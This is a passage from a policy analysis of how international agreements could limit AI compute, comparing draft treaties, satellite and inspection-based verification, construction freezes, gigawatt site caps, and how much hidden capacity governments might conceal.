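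The limits on speed make the limits on training harder to break. At 10^20 FLOP per second, Aguirre's maximum, a run would take 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, even if the chips always ran at peak speed. At the maximum in *A Narrow Path*, it would take more than three years. Scher and colleagues use the same reasoning for their much smaller clusters. A government that could check the speed of every cluster would therefore know roughly how long a forbidden run would take, even without seeing what the chips were doing.

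Aguirre's proposal and the Pause Button would rely mostly on the hardware to check compliance with their limits. Aguirre would have the United States first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and then have runs above 10^25 FLOP registered. Chips in a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on their use. Under a later international agreement, the hardware would also report to an agency modelled on the IAEA. Keep the Future Human argues that the narrow chip supply chain makes intrusive surveillance unnecessary.

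This could check far more than a satellite can, but much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect tamper-proof limits on chips to take several more years of research. Firmware that stops a chip until its owner gets a new licence could be ready within a year. But they rate its resistance to tampering as low, so a government determined to cheat could probably defeat it.

### The speed limits in megawatts

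An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that MIRI uses to define an H100-equivalent. This makes it possible to convert the speed limits into chips and then, at 1 kW per chip, into power:

| Threshold | Approximate H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Could a satellite check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 16 | Under 30 kW, with cooling | No |
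| *A Narrow Path*, licensing, 10^17 FLOP per second | 100 | 100 kW | No; the chips fit in a shipping container |
| *Keep the Future Human*, extra verification, 10^18 | 1,000 | 1 MW | No; the cooling looks like a hospital's |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban, 10^19 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Barely; this is the edge of what public research has detected |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban, 10^20 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Partly; the site is visible, but its exact speed and use are not |

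An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so these power figures would be about half as large if the treaty counted 8-bit operations. A treaty would have to specify which type of operation it counts.

The two highest limits are low by the standards of 2026. Colossus 2 has almost 15 times the computing power that Aguirre would allow one AI system, and nearly 150 times the limit in *A Narrow Path*. Even Alibaba's Zhangbei site, with an estimated 32,000 H100-equivalents, has three times that second limit. Satellites could easily show that sites like these were too large. They would be much less useful for judging a site close to the limit, and might miss a 10 MW site.

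The power a site needs also depends on its chips. A site with the efficiency of Colossus 2 would need about 85 MW of IT power to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, while one using the Huawei chips that Epoch AI assumes at Bayin Ulanqab would need about 180 MW. If negotiators turned Aguirre's limit into a single cap of 100 MW, China might well object, because American companies would get about twice as much computing from it as Chinese companies using those Huawei chips.

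According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre's limit applies to the computing that one AI system uses, so a 500 MW data center could comply by running several separate systems, each below the limit. If a satellite showed that a site was well under 100 MW, that would be good evidence that the site couldn't break the limit on its own. For a larger site, someone would have to see how the operator divided up the chips to know whether it was complying.

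A gigawatt cap is a much looser limit. A 1 GW site using H100s could do ten times as much computing as Aguirre would allow a single system, and it would hold more than 60,000 times as many chips as the largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored.

### How MIRI's draft would use national technical means

MIRI's draft would put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Large data centers could generally stay in place under their current owners, while operators of small clusters might have to move their chips. Each country would register its clusters, update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

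Finding all those clusters would be difficult. Scher and colleagues rate how useful various methods would be to foreign governments trying to check that another country had declared everything:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Supply chain records | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
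| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Very useful | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Very useful | Year 2 |

The times assume that the chips run at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the training limit in 12 days, and Scher and colleagues wouldn't rely on satellites to find it. They rate whistleblowers as very useful for every cluster size in the table, and black-market monitoring as very useful for all but the largest. The draft's Article V is more ambitious than these targets, since it gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold.

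Electricity supply would be another clue. Scher and colleagues point out that satellites can see the transmission lines that serve heavy users of power. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. Inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned one into a data center.

Satellites are important in the draft for checking the largest sites. They can show within days whether a government has left a big data center off its list, and they can keep monitoring the site without anyone's permission. Scher and colleagues consider a version of Article V that starts with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and later covers smaller ones. They compare this to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground explosions, but they worry that a slow start would give governments more chances to hide chips.

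The draft also relies on each government's own intelligence for a political reason: a country may be able to veto inspections on its own soil. A party that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. The host must grant access within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year unless the coalition's Executive Council changes the limit. The council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. If either vetoed an inspection, the other would have to rely on its satellites and spies.

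*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also defines a cluster that needs monitoring as one with more than 16 H100-equivalents. A council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would decide on challenge inspections by majority vote, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. That would make the threat of inspection more credible but would probably also make the treaty harder for either government to accept.

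The older treaties relied on satellites, but both drafts define national technical means to include aircraft, signals intelligence and "cyber" capabilities. Scher and colleagues also include the usual promise not to interfere with these means, so a country that found foreign hackers in a data center's network and threw them out might be accused of interfering with verification. Their draft protects only methods that are consistent with international law, and governments would surely disagree about whether the hacking was. The model article above doesn't define national technical means and would need to.

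Neither document recommends starting with a limit on construction. Scher and colleagues do sketch a gradual route as a possible scenario. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, and their governments would begin to track chips and make limited declarations. In the second, the two governments would exchange confidential reports each year, including the locations and capacities of their data centers, and announce major training runs in advance. In the third, they would negotiate limits on training and test ways of monitoring chips. The full agreement would follow in the fourth.

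The early exchange of site lists would make satellite monitoring easier, but nothing in the first two stages would stop either country from building. A construction moratorium could fit between the second and third stages, when both governments would know where the large sites were but wouldn't yet have tested methods for checking how they were used.

The If Anyone Builds It draft advises against smaller first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI's technical governance team is nevertheless working on proposals for governments that would rather start small. The disagreement with Wenger is mostly about how much time is left. If there are only a few years, a weak agreement could use up the political effort that a strong one needs, but construction continues while governments wait for a strong agreement if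 it is out of reach for now.

### Remote sensing in the verification studies

The studies that concentrate on verification all use satellites, and all combine them with inspectors. This table comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of the eight works:

| Proposal or study | Satellites | Power monitoring | Whistleblowers | On-site inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
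| *A Narrow Path* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No | No | No | No |
| Pause Button | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wasil and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*A Narrow Path* also combines satellites with inspectors. According to the same comparison, it relies on developer licences, official approval before training and a chip registry as well. Foreign governments couldn't check any of those from orbit.

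Harack and colleagues wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Koopmanschap and Barten classify the report as using satellites, aircraft and power monitoring to find hidden facilities, and separate methods to check what happens in known ones. The other studies make much the same division.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is the most positive about how soon satellites could help, rating both ordinary and thermal images as highly feasible within a year. Thermal images might pick out working data centers because the chips run and need cooling around the clock, which may keep the buildings at a nearly constant temperature. Bitcoin mines also run around the clock, so thermal images would be better for narrowing down a list of suspicious buildings than for identifying AI. For underground sites,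 the paper suggests adapting the geophysical sensors that intelligence agencies already use to detect tunnelling.

Baker and colleagues think satellites would work best alongside inspections of suspicious sites, where inspectors can settle questions that images leave open. They warn that data centers would be hard to find if they were well secured and hidden, for example underwater. They also suggest looking at suppliers, because a data center needs many specialised parts besides chips, and the companies that make those parts keep records.

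Their paper also offers some help with bitcoin mines. Outsiders can check the results of cryptocurrency mining quickly and with near certainty, without repeating the work. The owner of a large mine could therefore show how much mining the site had done, and a foreign government could compare that with the site's apparent power. A big shortfall in mining would be suspicious. This check would require the owner's cooperation but no entry to the building.

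Koopmanschap and Barten explain why satellites have such a limited role in these works. They divide enforcing a limit on computing into three tasks: watching the chips in known facilities, making sure new chips go to such facilities, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. Satellites help mainly with the third task, while the existing proposals pay more attention to the first.

If governments could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, because no more chips could reach such sites afterwards. Without chip tracking, members of a first-step agreement would have to keep searching for as long as it lasted, because factories would go on making chips that might end up in places the satellites had missed. This is a good reason to add Wenger's chip accounts early, even if inspections have to wait.

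### Starting inside the laboratory

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, AI Frontiers, 5 August 2026) proposes the opposite approach, starting with the most intrusive inspections. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies with broad physical access. They could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

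Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for better technology, because people can verify it now. AI companies already keep logs of their experiments, and most record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records and then question staff about anything odd. Many other verification designs try to check what a chip is doing without revealing its owner's secrets, but a government might defeat them by faking the chip's workload or tampering with the hardware.

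Inspections would let governments enforce rules that satellites can't verify. To stop AI systems from designing their successors, inspectors could first check whether the jobs that use the most computing are research into more capable models. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or how much computing a company spends on running its own models internally. They could also allow training that makes a model safer and block training that makes it much more capable. A construction moratorium would not restrict any of these activities at existing sites.

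Inspections would expose each country's most valuable companies to its main rival. Choussat and Khoja argue that inspections would reveal little that a determined rival couldn't get anyway. Researchers often change jobs and publish their work, companies share discoveries widely among their own staff, and a foreign government can recruit insiders or break into networks.

That argument probably goes too far. Stealing some secrets some of the time is different from having permanent access to everything, and companies would at least want to make theft difficult. Governments might accept the loss of secrecy after a frightening accident or during mass unemployment. Choussat and Khoja don't claim that the political will exists today, but they expect it to appear in roughly those circumstances.

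Inspectors in known laboratories would also need some assurance that there were no others elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose that the main chip makers hand over their production and sales records, so that the totals could be compared with the computing each country had declared. They mention satellite images and electricity use only as "an additional precaution". Complete records might be enough, but a government running a secret project could falsify those of its own chip makers, and satellite images would then matter more than Choussat and Khoja suggest.

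Wenger's limit could start with much less trust, but each government would learn very little from it about what the other's AI companies were doing. The governments would learn far more under Choussat and Khoja's proposal, but they would have to grant a level of access that neither has offered. Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, 15 years after SALT I.

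## How much would a construction freeze or gigawatt cap restrain AI development?

A cap of 1 GW per site would allow every training run whose size is publicly known, and companies could respond by building more sites. A construction freeze would restrain AI more because it would limit the world's total computing power. How much more depends on whether companies could finish sites already under construction and put better chips in existing ones.

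### The largest training run

The length of a training run is its size divided by the working speed of the site:

> time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed used)

Take a 1 GW site with a million H100-equivalents. Each can do 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a real run averages 40% of that, the whole site works at 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The same assumptions give these times for other sites and runs:

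| Size of run (FLOP) | For comparison | 10 MW | 100 MW | 500 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | The ban in MIRI's draft | 3 days | 7 hours | 83 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 10^26 | More than most Claude models of 2026 | 289 days | 29 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | xAI's Grok 4 | 4 years | 145 days | 29 days | 14 days |
| 10^27 | The loosest ban in the draft treaties | 8 years | 289 days | 58 days | 29 days |

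Scher and colleagues' times are shorter because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and half of peak speed.

A 1 GW site could exceed the compute limit in even the loosest proposed training ban in about a month, so a gigawatt cap can't replace any of these bans. A 10 MW cap would effectively prevent a 10^27 FLOP run on one site, because the run would take eight years. But a 10 MW site could still exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP every three days.

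Grok 4's training run is the largest that Epoch AI knows of, and many recent models took far less computing to train. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took much less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the 10^26 figure includes the later stages of training, and calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

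A 100 MW site could do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. To make the same run take a year, governments would have to cap sites at about 8 MW. Satellite detection methods in public research start to miss sites at around that size.

A gigawatt cap would mainly limit future training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it takes about 14 months to go from a run the size of Grok 4's to one of 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which a 1 GW site can do in 100 days. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the trend puts a run that large at around September 2026. Anthropic's figures suggest that at least one leading developer has been improving its models without following that trend.

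The cap would also stop sites from growing. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for another year, the largest site would have about 4.8 million H100-equivalents. A site with 1 GW of IT power and Colossus 2's efficiency would have about 1.2 million, a quarter as many.

A cap on each site's power would hardly change total computing power. Cutting Colossus 2 and New Carlisle to 1 GW of IT power each would remove 283 MW, less than 2% of the capacity Epoch AI tracks. Companies could then spread new capacity across more sites. The cap would therefore do little to limit the number of AI agents at work or research experiments, most of which don't need a million chips in one place.

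### What a one-year freeze would forgo

Two estimates that Epoch AI published in autumn 2026 allow a rough calculation. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because running a finished model depends on a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its raw speed.

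The table sets today's capacity at 1 and assumes that, without a freeze, the coming year would repeat the last one:

| Terms of the freeze | Computing capacity after a year | Agent capacity after a year |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| All work stops and nobody replaces chips | 1 | 1 |
| All work stops, but companies replace old chips | About 1.3 | About 2.4 |
| Companies may finish every site they have started | Close to 2.6 | Close to 4.6 |

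The strictest version, which bans replacing chips, would leave the world with about 60% less computing and almost 80% less agent capacity than it would otherwise have, but outside observers couldn't enforce that ban.

The third row is based on OpenAI, which has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into chips. OpenAI's power roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing roughly quadrupled, so computing per megawatt rose by about a third each year. The agent figure assumes that replacement chips would also improve the fleet's memory and links as much as last year's purchases did. The gain could be larger than a factor of 1.3 a year, since chip makers would have many new chips and nowhere else to put them.

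Exempting unfinished sites from a freeze would remove nearly all of its effect in the first year. Large sites take at least a year to build, so companies have already started most of the capacity that will open in the next 12 months. The gap in new openings would come a year or more later. AI developers could build several generations of models before the freeze had much effect. Anthropic's chart of its own progress, as 凤凰网 describes it, includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above the best one on sale. Exempting only halls whose frames were already standing would make the freeze take effect sooner.

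#### The loss in chips

If the 15.7 GW that Epoch AI tracks holds 46% of the world's AI computing, and the other sites are about as efficient, the world total is about 34 GW. At 1,000 to 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that is 34 to 41 million H100-equivalents. Given the confidence interval around the 46%, the total could be anywhere from 20 to 52 GW.

The annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) put global capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Another year of 2.6-fold growth would bring that to 44 million, close to the 40 million used here as a starting point. From 40 million, a strict one-year freeze would prevent the addition of about 64 million H100-equivalents, the capacity of more than 40 sites like Colossus 2.

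Growth may be slowing, in which case a freeze would forgo less capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the computing power of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023, before settling at 2.5-fold. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but this slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recognised no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI. If capacity would otherwise only have doubled over the year, a strict freeze would forgo half of the year-end capacity instead of 60%.

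Some of the loss would also be temporary. A ban on construction doesn't stop chip factories, so companies could stockpile chips and install them quickly once the freeze ended. Two governments that wanted the delay to last would need to limit chip production too, or at least keep track of where the chips went.

### Who would use the remaining capacity

A freeze would leave a great deal of computing power in place. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI hardware made from 2025 through 2027. It converts projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits chip production, into numbers of Nvidia's GB300 chips. With the most capable current models, agents running day and night on that hardware could supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That is 33 to 167 million agents, since a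 week has 168 hours and an employee works about 40 of them.

If chip output grows 2.5-fold each year, 2027 would account for almost two-thirds of the chips made from 2025 through 2027. The 2025 and 2026 chips alone could still run enough AI agents to match the working hours of about 50 to 250 million employees. The United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. This estimate unrealistically assumes that every chip runs agents, and it counts hours without considering the quality of the work, but models that need less compute would allow many more agents. A freeze that began at the end of 2026 would therefore come too late to keep the number of agents small.

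The leading developers could also keep growing for a while by taking capacity from everybody else. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 were:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Together these make 6.1 million, or a little over a third of Stanford's world total. According to Epoch AI, the rest probably goes to smaller developers, people running freely available models, and systems for biology, robotics, image generation and recommendations. OpenAI and Anthropic had 2.9 million between them. If they could buy as much of the rest as they wanted, each could quadruple its computing once more before they ran short, which would be about another year of growth at OpenAI's recent rate.

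They couldn't buy all of it, because Google and Meta want their own chips. But this kind of trade already happens. Anthropic now uses Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI built. A freeze would therefore probably hurt small developers and ordinary customers first. In May 2026, before any freeze, Epoch AI expected demand for AI to outrun supply soon, which would raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller ones.

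### Does AI research depend on new capacity?

Albert Wenger's case for a limit on new gigawatts rests on his claim that self-improving AI needs huge additions of capacity, but his post on Continuations gives no evidence for it. The claim matters because a freeze that slowed service to customers but not AI research would miss its main target.

Some evidence supports Wenger's view. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs, and other developers show a similar pattern. AI researchers evidently think testing ideas is worth a great deal of computing. If AI agents produced ten times as many ideas, developers would presumably want to run many more tests.

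A simple model shows why this could hold them back. Suppose experiments take up a share *w* of the time in a research project and that AI speeds up all the other work by a factor of *s*. If the experiments take as long as before, the project speeds up by:

> 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI makes the rest of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI researchers could at most double the pace. If experiments take up a tenth of the time, the same tenfold improvement makes the project 5.3 times as fast. The case for a freeze is much stronger if the true share is closer to half than to a tenth.

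But developers don't need new buildings to run more experiments. OpenAI could almost double its research computing by taking capacity away from its customers, and satellites would not detect the change. In the first example, this would halve the time experiments take and raise the speed-up from 1.8 to 3.3. OpenAI would lose most of its revenue, so a company might be reluctant to do this, but a government that believed it was in a race might order it.

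Developers are already increasing AI researchers' computing faster than construction can explain. OpenAI's researchers are doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, valued at the prices that customers pay (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). OpenAI's total computing grows by only about 12% a month at its 2025 rate, so most of the increase in agent use must come from giving agents a larger share of the existing computing or running them more efficiently. That can't go on for long, since 12 monthly doublings would multiply use by more than 4,000, and at some point the agents would need more computing than OpenAI has.

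The compute needed for experiments may also be falling. If a run of less than 10^26 FLOP can produce a leading model, then a 1 GW site could do about 35 such runs in 100 days. Most experiments are much smaller. Epoch AI calculates that a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously handle dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. Better researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them, although some effects may appear only in very large models.

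The evidence supports a weaker claim than Wenger's. A freeze would limit how many experiments AI researchers could run and would probably slow them down, more so as they became more capable. But they could start improving AI systems with today's data centers. How far they would get before running out of computing power depends on *w*, which probably varies a lot between kinds of research.

Developers hold much of the information that could narrow estimates of how much a freeze or cap would restrain AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI itself performs and how a company allocates its computing power. If a first-step agreement asked developers to publish both measurements, governments could tell whether computing power was shifting from serving customers to research, though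 they would have to trust the companies' figures.

### Lawful ways round

Companies could do a good deal to get around these limits without breaking them, and without the hidden sites that the next section covers.

Computing per megawatt rises by about a third each year as chips improve. This would weaken a construction freeze most, because capacity would otherwise stay fixed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading systems had been doubling in performance every nine months by using both more chips and better ones, and a freeze would stop only the growth in the number of chips. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year than in the second, but their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average chip shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful than in the previous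 quarter.

Spreading work across several sites weakens a site cap most. About 200 of the 5,000-chip clusters that Scher and Thiergart describe would match a 1 GW site, if the links between them didn't slow the work. Spreading the work makes no difference to a national ceiling, and under a freeze it only lets developers combine the sites they already have. Daley treats a run spread across companies or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, because observers may know about every site without knowing that the sites are working together.

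**Better algorithms.** MIRI cites a past trend in which the computing needed for training fell by two-thirds a year. If that continues, a 1 GW site could in three years train a model that would need 27 GW today. A site cap, like any limit on the size of training runs, would weaken at the same rate unless governments kept lowering it. Stanford HAI reports that one 2025 model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), thanks partly to better selection of its training data.

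OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that would account for better algorithms. Developers would set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict text, and would wait at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Foreign governments also couldn't measure loss from outside.

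A finished model can often do better if it spends more computing on each question, for example by working through a problem at length or making several attempts. Daley notes that this can add abilities without a new training run, so it weakens limits on training more than other limits. A freeze or national cap still has some effect, because the extra computing takes up chips that could be doing other work. But Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

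#### The effect on the overall pace

Multiplying the growth in computing by the gain in training efficiency gives a rough estimate of growth in effective capacity. Without a freeze, computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and each unit of computing achieves three times as much, so effective capacity grows about 7.8-fold a year. Under the strictest freeze, it grows threefold, from efficiency gains alone. If companies can replace their chips, it grows about fourfold.

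| | Growth in effective capacity per year | Time to make a normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 7.8-fold | 12 months |
| Freeze with chip replacement | 4-fold | 18 months |
| Strictest freeze | 3-fold | 22 months |

A lasting freeze would therefore slow progress by about a third to a half on this measure, which is substantial for a rule that governments could start checking by satellite. It would slow the leading developers less in the first year, while they could still buy capacity from others.

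The estimate assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate, which a freeze could raise or lower. Fewer experiments might slow improvement. But if AI researchers increased the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold using only the existing data centers, effective capacity would grow faster under the strictest freeze than it does now without one.

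## How much cheating could go unseen, and could the agreement give false security?

A determined government might be able to hide a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. That would hardly matter under a gigawatt cap, but it would defeat the purpose of an agreement like MIRI's, which allows no more than 16 unmonitored chips in one cluster. However, everyone might obey a coarse limit like the gigawatt cap and still feel safer than they should.

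### Estimates of hidden capacity

One way to estimate hidden capacity is to compare the number of chips sold with the number accounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to specific companies and assigned another 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

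The amount of deliberately hidden computing is probably much smaller. According to Epoch AI, the most important "other" owners are probably small cloud companies that specialise in AI, and most of them have no reason to hide. But the upper limit is uncertain, because Epoch AI tracks who owns the chips and not where they are. A well-known company could keep some of its chips in a building that nobody has noticed.

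Chips also take time to get from the factory to the data hall. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a lag of three months and estimates that, of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, so about 4 million were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Anyone checking the accounts would struggle to tell whether a missing chip was delayed or diverted.

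Smuggling shows that chips can go missing on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing. Indictments and news reports cover nearly 300,000, though prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in court. In one case, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites.

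Smuggled chips are missing from export records, but many are probably in ordinary Chinese data centers that a satellite can photograph. A limit on buildings would cover those data centers whatever they contained, while a limit on chips would require counting the smuggled ones, with little help from American sales records.

A hidden cluster also needs a building, power and cooling. Public methods can mostly find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and suggests that a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly. Both judgments are uncertain because researchers have hardly studied active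 concealment.

*AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 40,000 to 560,000 of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents in the world today.

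That estimate assumes the United States carries out Plan A's other policies well. A first-step agreement would probably have fewer safeguards, so the share could be higher. The AI Futures Project's staff had different intuitions about secret projects, and the group says it remains very uncertain.

### Why coarse limits tolerate more cheating

The same hidden site can be trivial under one agreement and decisive under another:

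| Limit | Computing it allows | Hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents | Hidden site of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW cap on each site | About 1 million at one site | 1% of one permitted site | 10% |
| Strict worldwide freeze | About 40 million in total | 0.025% of the total | 0.25% |
| *A Narrow Path*'s ban | About 10,000 in one cluster | Equal to the limit | 10 times the limit |
| MIRI draft | 16 in an unmonitored cluster | 625 times the limit | 6,250 times the limit |

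Under a gigawatt cap, an owner has no reason to hide a 10 MW site, because they could build it openly and use it for anything. Hiding such a site is useful only under a freeze or a national ceiling, where any addition is a violation.

Even then, comparing a hidden site with the world total can mislead, because the same site adds a larger share to a country with less computing. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. One hidden site of 100,000 would have added about 6% to that, and ten would have added more than half. The same site would add a smaller share to the United States' total, which is much larger. A government that added hidden sites every year during a long freeze could also build a lead that no single site would give it.

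Coarse limits can tolerate some cheating, partly because a cheater has less to gain when the rules already allow so much. This tolerance will shrink as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency keeps improving at its past rate, a hidden 10 MW site three years from now could do the work of a 270 MW site today. Negotiators who decide that 10 MW is too small to worry about should therefore give that decision an expiry date.

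### When cheating pays

Antonia Chayes, a scholar of international politics and law, wrote after the September 11 attacks that verification has to deter the would-be violator and reassure the party that complies. *SALT II*, an American paper defending the verification of SALT I's successor, defined verification as adequate if it made the chances of timely discovery "high enough to deter a significant violation".

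Simple arithmetic shows how high that is. Let *G* be what a government gains from a violation that nobody detects, *L* what it loses if others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. Assume for now that a government loses the gain when others catch it. Cheating then pays on average when:

> (1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G ÷ (G + L)

| Penalty compared with the gain | Chance of detection needed to deter |
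|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Three times as large | 25% |
| Nine times as large | 10% |

In its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI assumed that journalists and authorities had detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, with a middle value of 25%. It based the middle value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If a government faced the same 25% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be at least three times the gain to deter it. The comparison is rough because the smugglers moved chips through many private dealers, whereas a secret state project might be one large building guarded by the military.

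The assumption that the cheater loses its gain may also be wrong. A government could train a forbidden model, copy it, and keep the copies after inspectors or satellites expose the site. It would then expect a net gain from cheating whenever *p* is less than *G* ÷ *L*. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection doesn't deter. Daley also points out that if detection comes only after developers have trained and copied the model, it reveals the violation too late to prevent it.

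Coarse limits do better here as well, because the gain from a small violation is small. If a hidden site is worth only a hundredth of what its owner would lose from exposure, a 1% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But if leaders think a modest lead in AI would become permanent, they might value the gain so highly that no realistic penalty could match it. Daley doubts that the leader in such a race would accept monitoring at all.

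#### Several hidden sites

A government that wanted a large hidden capacity might divide it among several places, and each would have to stay secret. If the chance of finding each site is *q* and the discoveries are independent, the chance that all *n* sites stay hidden is (1 − *q*)^*n*:

| Chance of finding each site | 1 site | 5 sites | 10 sites | 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
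| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
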